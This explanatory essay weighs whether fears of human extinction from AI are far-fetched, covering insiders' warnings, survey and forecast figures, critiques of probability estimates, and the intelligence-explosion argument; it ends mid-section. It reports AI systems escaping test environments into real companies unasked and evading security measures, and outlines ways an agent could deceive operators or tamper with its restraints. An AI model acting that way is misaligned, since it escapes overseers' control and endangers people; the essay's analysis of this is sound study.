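# Are fears of human extinction from AI far-fetched, and what do they show about AI's capabilities?

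## What the warnings say and what is in dispute

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems kill every human being, or give some people the means to do it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about its likelihood for well over a decade. Unusually, some of the most worried people run or work for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Critics answer that the fear is speculation or a sales pitch. A third group sets aside the question of extinction and takes the developers' alarm as a sign of how capable the technology has become. The debate stayed mostly among specialists for years, until a resignation in September 2026 brought it to a mass audience.

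### The posts of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first large stage in building a model, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and, in a widely repeated sentence, that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

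NDTV printed most of Coxon's thread, which also makes more specific claims. He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and admit to fear in private. He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel locked into a race because they believe nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

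The famous sentence is a weaker claim than it seems, because it reports what other people believe without any argument that they are right, and "could" fits a chance of one in a hundred as well as one in two. It is also in tension with Coxon's statement in the same thread that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalised" what is at stake. In interviews he was less alarmed about the present and more alarmed about the near future. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, since they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale, and told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. According to Super Biznes' *Twórcy sztucznej inteligencji boją się własnego dzieła*, he told the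 BBC that without a slowdown there was a high probability that everyone might soon die.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, or by about 2036, which is several years later than the date in Coxon's sentence. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He added that he thought the risk from present models was low. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that the 10% is one man's estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. GDN Online noted that he did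 not explain how AI would kill everyone.

A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, leads work on scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise AI systems whose output is too difficult to check directly. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

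Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Two days after the resignation, Fortune (2026) put the count at over 150 million, and later that month Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* put it at more than 170 million. Within days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain asked for a treaty on superintelligence. But a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

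This reach is not evidence for the claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's thread with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 came with a nearly identical complaint and drew 6.1 million views; Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the thread's reach mostly to timing. American opinion had turned against data centres in the spring of 2026, so Coxon had an audience that was already angry at the industry. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

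### Earlier warnings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first widely read account of this worry. He argued that a machine much cleverer than people might gain decisive power over them, and that nothing guarantees its goals would match theirs.

Two public documents followed in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major laboratory paused its training. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,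 as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger. The statement gives no probability of extinction and no account of how AI might cause it, which helps explain why so many people could agree to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were far less guarded in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. The book became a bestseller, as Singal recounts in *Will AI Kill You?*. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By the time Coxon resigned, people senior to him had been saying similar things for more than three years.

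### What the words mean

Much of the dispute comes from people using one word for several outcomes. *Extinction risk* is the chance that every human dies. *Existential risk* also includes the chance of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. Since extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a person's estimate of existential risk must be at least as high as their estimate of extinction risk over the same period to be consistent, and it may be much higher.

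*P(doom)* is insiders' slang for a person's own stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The figure from Hubinger, who works for Amodei, was about half that, but it was for the death of all humans within ten years. The two estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different outcomes.

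*Superintelligence* means an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. People can disagree about exactly which systems would qualify, but neither Coxon nor Hubinger claims that one exists. They fear it could be reached through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes this as something a hypothetical future system might do, while Hubinger wrote that it was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Both can be partly right, because AI can take over some of the research long before it takes over all of it.

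*Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It doesn't require malice. In the standard illustration, which Singal retells, an imagined machine given the job of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Marks gives a real and much smaller example from the summer of 2026, when AI systems from more than one developer hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, though no one had asked them to. Severe misalignment may lead to *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

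### The case for extinction in three premises

With those terms in hand, the argument is short enough to write out:

1. AI becomes powerful enough to overcome humanity if it acts against us.
2. It escapes human control.
3. It then kills everyone.

Axios quoted nearly the same argument from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon's resignation. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history, but it would leave some 800 million alive and so would not be extinction. Christiano's version therefore includes the first two premises but not the third, and Marks's phrase "similarly bad outcomes" also falls short of the third.

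The premises form a chain, so their probabilities multiply:

P(extinction) = P(powerful enough) × P(escapes, if powerful enough) × P(kills everyone, if escaped)

None of the three factors can be smaller than their product, so anyone who reaches Hubinger's 10% this way must give each step at least 10%, or about 46% if all three are equally likely. Two people can agree on most of the argument and still reach very different estimates. For example, someone who gives 90% to the first premise, 50% to the second and 2% to the third (the numbers are invented) sees an appalling 45% chance that people lose control of a very powerful AI, but only a 0.9% chance of extinction.

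Another route to extinction does not depend on the second premise. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. A system that did exactly as it was told could help a small group build a weapon that kills on an enormous scale. Nielsen says that many people find a "rogue" AI implausible and wrongly conclude that they can dismiss the whole risk. The formula above omits this route, so a complete estimate would have to add it. The route would still need something like the third premise, because even a terrible weapon might not kill everybody.

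### Four claims under one heading

The public argument after Coxon's posts often ran together four claims that need different evidence:

- Extinction is likely. The evidence here is whatever supports or undermines the three premises.
- The people giving the warnings are sincere. What matters for this is what they say in private, what they stand to gain, and what they give up.
- AI is very capable, or soon will be. Tests of AI systems and records of their use bear on this directly.
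- Outsiders believe that AI is very capable. Opinion polls and share prices can show that, and the belief could be mistaken.

Even the word "likely" needs care, because Hubinger's figure is a minimum that does not rule out thinking humanity will probably survive. The figure is alarming because so much would be lost. Axios argued that hardly anyone would board an aircraft if the maker's head of safety put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

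Coxon's line "This is not a marketing stunt" is about sincerity. Even if it is entirely true, the researchers could be sincerely wrong. It is easy to move from saying they are sincere to saying they are right, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* comes close to doing so. Its editors call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also say it would be reckless not to take the insiders seriously, given that they see models the public hasn't seen. That access is a reason to listen to them about what the models can do, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether a future system would kill everyone, which no unreleased model can settle. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* separates sincerity from accuracy. It allows that many of the speakers are in good faith but says they have no framework for assigning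 their percentages.

Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public. If he is right about where the story came from, that is a reason to look harder at the motives of those who tell it, but it doesn't make the three premises any weaker or stronger.

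Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the industry's claims, accepts some of the four points and rejects others. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that at least some companies really believe in the danger, and he credits Coxon with helping to show what their staff are thinking. He rejects extinction by 2030 outright. He writes that machines are not superintelligent now, though presumably they will be one day. Even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together would lead to the death of every human. He has never seen anyone in the worried camp do this well. Marcus thinks the warnings impress outsiders a good deal, and he complains that venture capitalists invest billions more each time they hear one.

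## What makes a fear speculative, and what the probability estimates are worth

"Far-fetched" can mean several things. For Marcus, it means that nobody has explained how every last person would die. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, meant something looser. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), he wanted full attention on the problems AI causes today and was sceptical of speculative, somewhat futuristic predictions about its future abilities.

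Calling a fear "speculative" can mean at least five things: that the event is improbable, that there is no evidence for it, that nobody can test it, that nobody has said how it would happen, or that nobody can estimate its probability. A fear can be speculative in one of these senses without being speculative in the others.

### Five charges in one word

A danger can be unlikely and still be well understood. An asteroid big enough to wreck civilisation is very unlikely to hit the Earth this century, but people don't generally consider the risk speculative. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who distrust forecasts of AI extinction, explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how rare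 large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

Whether a fear lacks evidence depends on what you accept as evidence. If only earlier cases count, there can be no evidence for anything that hasn't happened yet. But in May 1969, two months before the first Moon landing, Apollo 10 flew the landing craft to within about 16 kilometres of the surface, and people could learn a lot from that flight about whether a landing was possible. AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody would be left to study it if it did. There is still some evidence about parts of that scenario, such as the break-outs from test environments that Marks described. It is therefore too strong to say there is no evidence, though people disagree about how closely those break-outs resemble what an extinction would involve.

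It would be strange to call the fear of full-scale nuclear war far-fetched, even though such a war has never happened, can't be tested by experiment, and has no trustworthy probability estimate. Everyone knows roughly how it would go, since the missiles exist and governments have plans for firing them.

The lack of a mechanism therefore looks like the most serious of the charges, but it isn't decisive. Alfred Wegener was right when he argued in 1912 that the continents move, but he couldn't explain convincingly what moved them, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. A missing mechanism should still lower anyone's confidence, and Marcus is entitled to ask for one.

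As an example of a claim that no one should take on trust, Narayanan and Kapoor give an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth in the next ten years. Nearly all the criticisms apply to that claim, and there aren't even partial results to argue over. The fear of extinction by AI is less speculative than that, but more speculative than the fear of nuclear war. Nobody can test the whole of it or derive a probability for it from well-tested theory, but there is evidence on some of its parts, and several people have proposed mechanisms. Much of the disagreement is about whether those mechanisms would work.

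### Andreessen's argument that the fear is unscientific

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned the charge about testing into a full argument in an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, rebuilt it as a chain of premises. Leaving out the intermediate conclusions, it runs like this:

1. Arguments that AI threatens human existence offer no testable hypothesis, no predictive model and no way of being proved wrong.
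2. Claims like that are religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary (unstated).
5. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world and yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.
6. A self-contradictory argument can't be a sound scientific claim (unstated).
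7. Arguments that are both unfalsifiable and contradictory are unfounded speculation (unstated).

The conclusion is that the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence is unfounded speculation and no legitimate scientific concern.

Language models, not Andreessen, worded the unstated premises. Koçak and colleagues had the models summarise each guest's views, extract the premises, and fill the gaps on the assumption that the speaker meant the argument to be coherent. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of these chains of premises, from 30 summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. They checked the chains against the summaries and not the recordings, so the list is best treated as a fair reconstruction.

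The standard in the first two premises comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim has to rule something out. Some versions of the fear easily meet this standard. For example, "AI will kill everyone by 2030" will be false if people are still alive in 2031. Hubinger's claim is harder to refute, because a chance of more than 10% within ten years is compatible with everybody surviving. The reassuring claim that AI will never kill everyone is also hard to refute, because if it turned out to be false, nobody would be alive to record that.

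The usual reply to Andreessen is that people can test individual premises even though they can't test the conclusion. Koçak and colleagues compare his argument with one that Yudkowsky made on the same podcast. Yudkowsky said the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get round security measures. Researchers can test real systems for all three abilities, and the results could come out either way. In 2026 several systems did get round security measures, which shows that this part of the story can be tested, though not that the systems could kill anyone.

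That reply answers the first premise as stated, but not a stronger version of Andreessen's complaint. If a model behaves well in every test, a worried researcher can still say that it was hiding its intentions, or that the danger begins only with a more powerful model. If bad results confirm the fear but good results never count against it, the tests can't show whether the fear is justified. It is fair to ask people to say in advance which results would lower their estimate, and by how much.

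The charge of contradiction is weaker because ability and purpose are different things. A system could be extremely good at reaching a goal and still have the wrong goal. It is unclear whether a system that clever would also understand that its makers wanted something else, and care, but supposing it wouldn't is not a contradiction.

Whether the claim that AI could cause human extinction is extraordinary depends on the comparison. It is extraordinary compared with the record of past technologies, none of which has killed everyone, but less so given that most species that ever lived are extinct.

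Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what may count as evidence, which isn't typical of the wider debate. Koçak and colleagues compared 7,477 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk from the podcast and looked for the root disagreements, those that don't depend on any other. Claims of present or past fact made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. The arguments came from one podcast's guests and were sorted by language models, but the results suggest that the two sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree about what will follow from them.

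### Whether theory could stand in for a test

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that unless we are already confident that AI can't cause extinction, we shouldn't test whether it can. Even gathering indirect evidence usually means building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. So they ask whether a theoretical model could help.

They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it without limit, would end with everyone dead. Their argument for it gives at least an outline of the sort of mechanism Marcus asks for. People can't specify everything they value, and an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, though people need those surroundings to live. A powerful enough agent can get around restrictions by working through people, building copies or tools, tampering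 with the restraints, or doing something nobody foresaw.

They then ask what features a model would need to be useful for checking this argument. It can't have ready-made actions labelled "help" and "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of the argument. It must let the agent dismantle nearly everything in it, allow an outcome that represents extinction, and give the agent at least one of those ways to get around its restrictions. A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out the agent's best strategy. They can do that for toy problems and some variants of poker, but these are far too simple to capture the argument. The real world has all the other features, but nobody can work out the agent's best strategy there.

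They conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to assess the risk of extinction by AI, whether or not the risk is real. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and it concerns only unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice. They also think researchers could split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. Their conclusion supports half of Andreessen's first premise, since the claim is hard to test as a whole. But it undercuts the step from "untestable" to "unfounded", because a real danger could also be untestable.

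### Who has to prove what

If nobody can settle the matter, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Andreessen puts it on the people making the extraordinary claim. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants governments to restrict AI, because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is why they look hard for reasons the estimates might be too high and set aside reasons they might be too low.

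In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, a reader, Aryeh Englander, asked how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse.

Englander seems right about that. A burden of proof is a rule about what to do while nobody knows, not evidence of how likely the danger is. We also tend to put the burden on whoever wants to do the risky thing, as when a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Who bears the burden therefore depends on which act counts as the intervention. Someone who sees AI development as ordinary business will think a ban needs justifying, while someone who sees superintelligence as a reckless experiment on everyone else will think the experiment does.

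But the drug rule can't apply to every frightening story. Narayanan and Kapoor bring up Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, then any chance of it, however silly the story, outweighs everything else a government might do. A story needs some credibility, from a plausible mechanism and evidence on its parts, before the burden of proof shifts to the people who doubt it.

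### What people answered, and what the language models answered

Several groups have tried to estimate the risk anyway. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues and gave each person one of three wordings of the extinction question at random. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the results for the most general wording, which 1,321 people answered. These respondents estimated the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date specified.

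AI Impacts ran the next survey wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022. Over several months, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In November 2026, Kauk's own study put the general survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers.

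| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean or spread | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean 16.2%; middle 90% from 0% to 70% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | Mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% | AI as Normal Technology |
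| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about 0% to 1% | AI as Normal Technology |
| Language models, November 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% | Kauk |

The survey question includes futures in which people survive without power, so its answers are not estimates of extinction risk. The tournament question was about extinction by a set date, which is one reason the tournament's figures are lower.

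The researchers' median doubled between the waves, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median. In both waves, a minority with very high answers pulled the mean far above the median. In the later wave, with the three wordings pooled, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, so the worry extends beyond a few outspoken insiders, at least among the people who replied.

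Nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and nobody knows whether they worry less than those who did. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues. Respondents may also not know the arguments well, since Severin Field's survey of AI experts found gaps in their knowledge of basic safety concepts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by noting that respondents were randomly assigned different wordings of the question, all of which produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. One wording asked about the next hundred years, and a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time.

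That is a fair check on wording, but the answers to another pair of questions in the survey were much less consistent. Researchers in the later wave gave 2042 as the year by which machines are as likely as not to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when it will be possible to automate every occupation. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupations would take another 56 years. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Since a change of wording can move an answer by half a century, the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

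The tournament is more careful, and it mainly shows how much the two groups disagreed. The specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the organisers' finding that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. If they had to trust either group, they say, they would choose the superforecasters, because training in forecasting usually matters more than knowledge of the subject. But the evidence for that comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve fairly soon, and it may not apply to forecasts for the year 2100.

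In the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of the people alive dying within five years. That is less final than extinction, so this estimate measures something quite different from the researchers' 10%.

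Individual insiders' numbers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance is at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high.

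The language models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes the earlier surveys and the arguments about them, so their close agreement is not equivalent to a consensus of 241 experts. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' training, in which case treating them as new evidence would count the same human opinions twice.

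The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. When models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed, but the top of the range they gave was higher. Neither pattern shows that more capable models judge the danger more accurately, and newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones. Models chose loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, but the prompt offered only four causes.

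Kauk also used a single English prompt, and he says that a model's output is not a belief. But the study does measure what a person is likely to read after asking a chatbot about extinction. That person would get an impression of agreement that doesn't exist among human experts.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all these figures. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for human extinction from AI.

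One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. According to the essay, we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

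Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a trusted theory, as with asteroid impacts. There is no such theory of technological progress and government policy. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by guessing how much computation a brain performs, but that guess is shaky, and it can't be used to work out how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". People can reasonably trust the judgement of someone with a good record, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a record could ever show who is good at forecasting extinction.

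Suppose two people forecast a vast number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fay always gives the true probability. Guy does too, except that he never goes below 1%. Fay is the better forecaster, but Guy is wrong only about the one event in a hundred whose true probability is under 1%, and then by less than a percentage point. If ε is Guy's lowest forecast (here 0.01), the gap between their average scores is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, which uses the squared error, the gap is of the order of ε³. The random error in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two forecasters apart takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under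 the Brier rule.

A person who puts a risk at 1% when it is really one in a million can still have an excellent record on everyday questions. This seems to be the best point in the essay, because it applies to any very rare event, not just those involving AI. It also explains why the tournament couldn't settle which group to believe.

This objection is strongest if the true risk is tiny, however, and someone who thinks the risk is 30% isn't talking about a rare event. Some forecasts of milestones on the way to extinction can also be scored soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and each group's median was between 3 and 4 hours. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting milestones like this.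 Such forecasts can show who understands the pace of AI, though someone could be right about the pace and badly wrong about whether the resulting AI kills anyone.

They also give reasons to expect the figures to be inflated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Officials may also not know what to do with the estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

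However, refusing to put a number on the risk does not make it small. If the forecasts are worthless, the superforecasters' 0.38% is as worthless as Irving's 50%, and the honest position is a very wide range. Officials can decline to state a probability, but they still have to decide how much to spend and what to allow, and in doing so they treat the risk as having some size. Narayanan and Kapoor do the same when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, because they are comparing two probabilities that nobody can measure.

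They still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and are useful even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts that, but asks whether the policies shouldn't also be useful if the risk is high. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the essay's title suggests. The essay's argument is a good reason not to tell a minister that the risk is 10% and work out a budget from it, but it gives little reason to assume that the risk is near zero.

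A reader's comment under the essay points to another difficulty. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk as if nobody will act on it, then estimate how much a defence would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because people both create the danger and work to make the systems more controllable. Williams at least states the assumptions about regulation behind the 70% estimate. Most p(doom) figures come with no such statement, so two people with the same view of the technology could give different numbers because one has more faith in governments.

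### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can at least show the working. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, which cut the argument into six steps, all to happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
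3. Building ones with safe aims is much harder than building ones with unsafe aims that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways nobody intended and do great damage.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the probabilities multiply, as they did for the three premises. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. This is an estimate of existential risk rather than extinction, since step six can happen without anyone dying.

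The method is sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. If every step gets 0.6, the product is about 5%. At 0.8 it is about 26%, and at 0.9 about 53%. Someone can therefore find every step more likely than not and still think catastrophe improbable, while someone who is nearly sure of every step ends up only slightly above even odds. Raising each step's probability by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the total about eleven times larger. Few people could credibly say whether their confidence in a particular step is 0.6 or 0.8.

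People also easily forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. They may give step four a low number while picturing today's chatbots instead of a world in which the first three steps have come true. Yudkowsky describes a related mistake, the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest-sounding probability.

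Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, accounts for the uncertainty in each step and arrives at a lower figure, about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He says that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in the steps spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six steps has a probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, we can't tell which, and the steps are unrelated. The average for each step is 0.6, so the average total is again about 5%. But in roughly two cases out of three, at least three of the steps are low and the total is 2% or less. Most of the average risk comes from the minority of cases in which nearly every step is high.

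Knowing that we are probably in one of the safer cases is useful, but it doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe for anyone who has to decide now. If they can't tell which case they are in, their chance is the average across all the cases, which is still 5%.

A more basic objection is that a chain describes only one route to disaster. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 5% chance. One is a misaligned system, another is a weapon that an obedient system helps someone build, and the third is something nobody has thought of. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If they overlap completely, it stays at 5%, and it can never exceed their sum, 15%. Carlsmith's figure covers only the misaligned system, so it is a lower bound on the total risk.

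The same thing can happen within a single step. Kovarik and colleagues list four ways for an agent to get round its restrictions. If safeguards have a 70% chance of stopping each one, and the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. A forecaster who thought of only one way would estimate 30%.

Nate Soares goes further and argues that the chain should be reversed, because humanity has to get many things right and any one failure could be enough to cause extinction. If people have to get six things right, each with a 90% chance of success, their chance of surviving is 53%. Multiplication can't settle which picture is correct, because that depends on whether people could notice a failure at one step and recover before the next.

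## Whether AI will become powerful enough

Coxon and Hubinger both think that present models pose little or no risk of extinction. The premise that AI will become powerful enough to overcome humanity is therefore a forecast about systems nobody has built yet. The best-known argument for it is that recursive self-improvement will make progress too fast for people to follow. If so, the shortcomings of today's models might disappear within months, so they are not very reassuring.

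### The intelligence explosion

The classic version of this idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. His argument runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
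2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good was hopeful about this. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also forecast that someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, an online list of failed predictions, includes this forecast in its entry *I. J. Good*. The missed date counts against his forecasting but has no bearing on the argument.

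The weak point is the phrase "and so on". Suppose intelligence could be measured in percentages, and the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. If every later machine also manages a 10% gain, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each gain is only four-fifths of the one before (10%, then 8%, then 6.4%), no machine is ever more than about 63% more intelligent than the first, even though the improvements never stop. Good's premises fit both cases, so anyone who expects an explosion has to show that the gains won't shrink like this.

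The philosopher David Chalmers argued for what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he wrote that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

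Bostrom offered a formula instead:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

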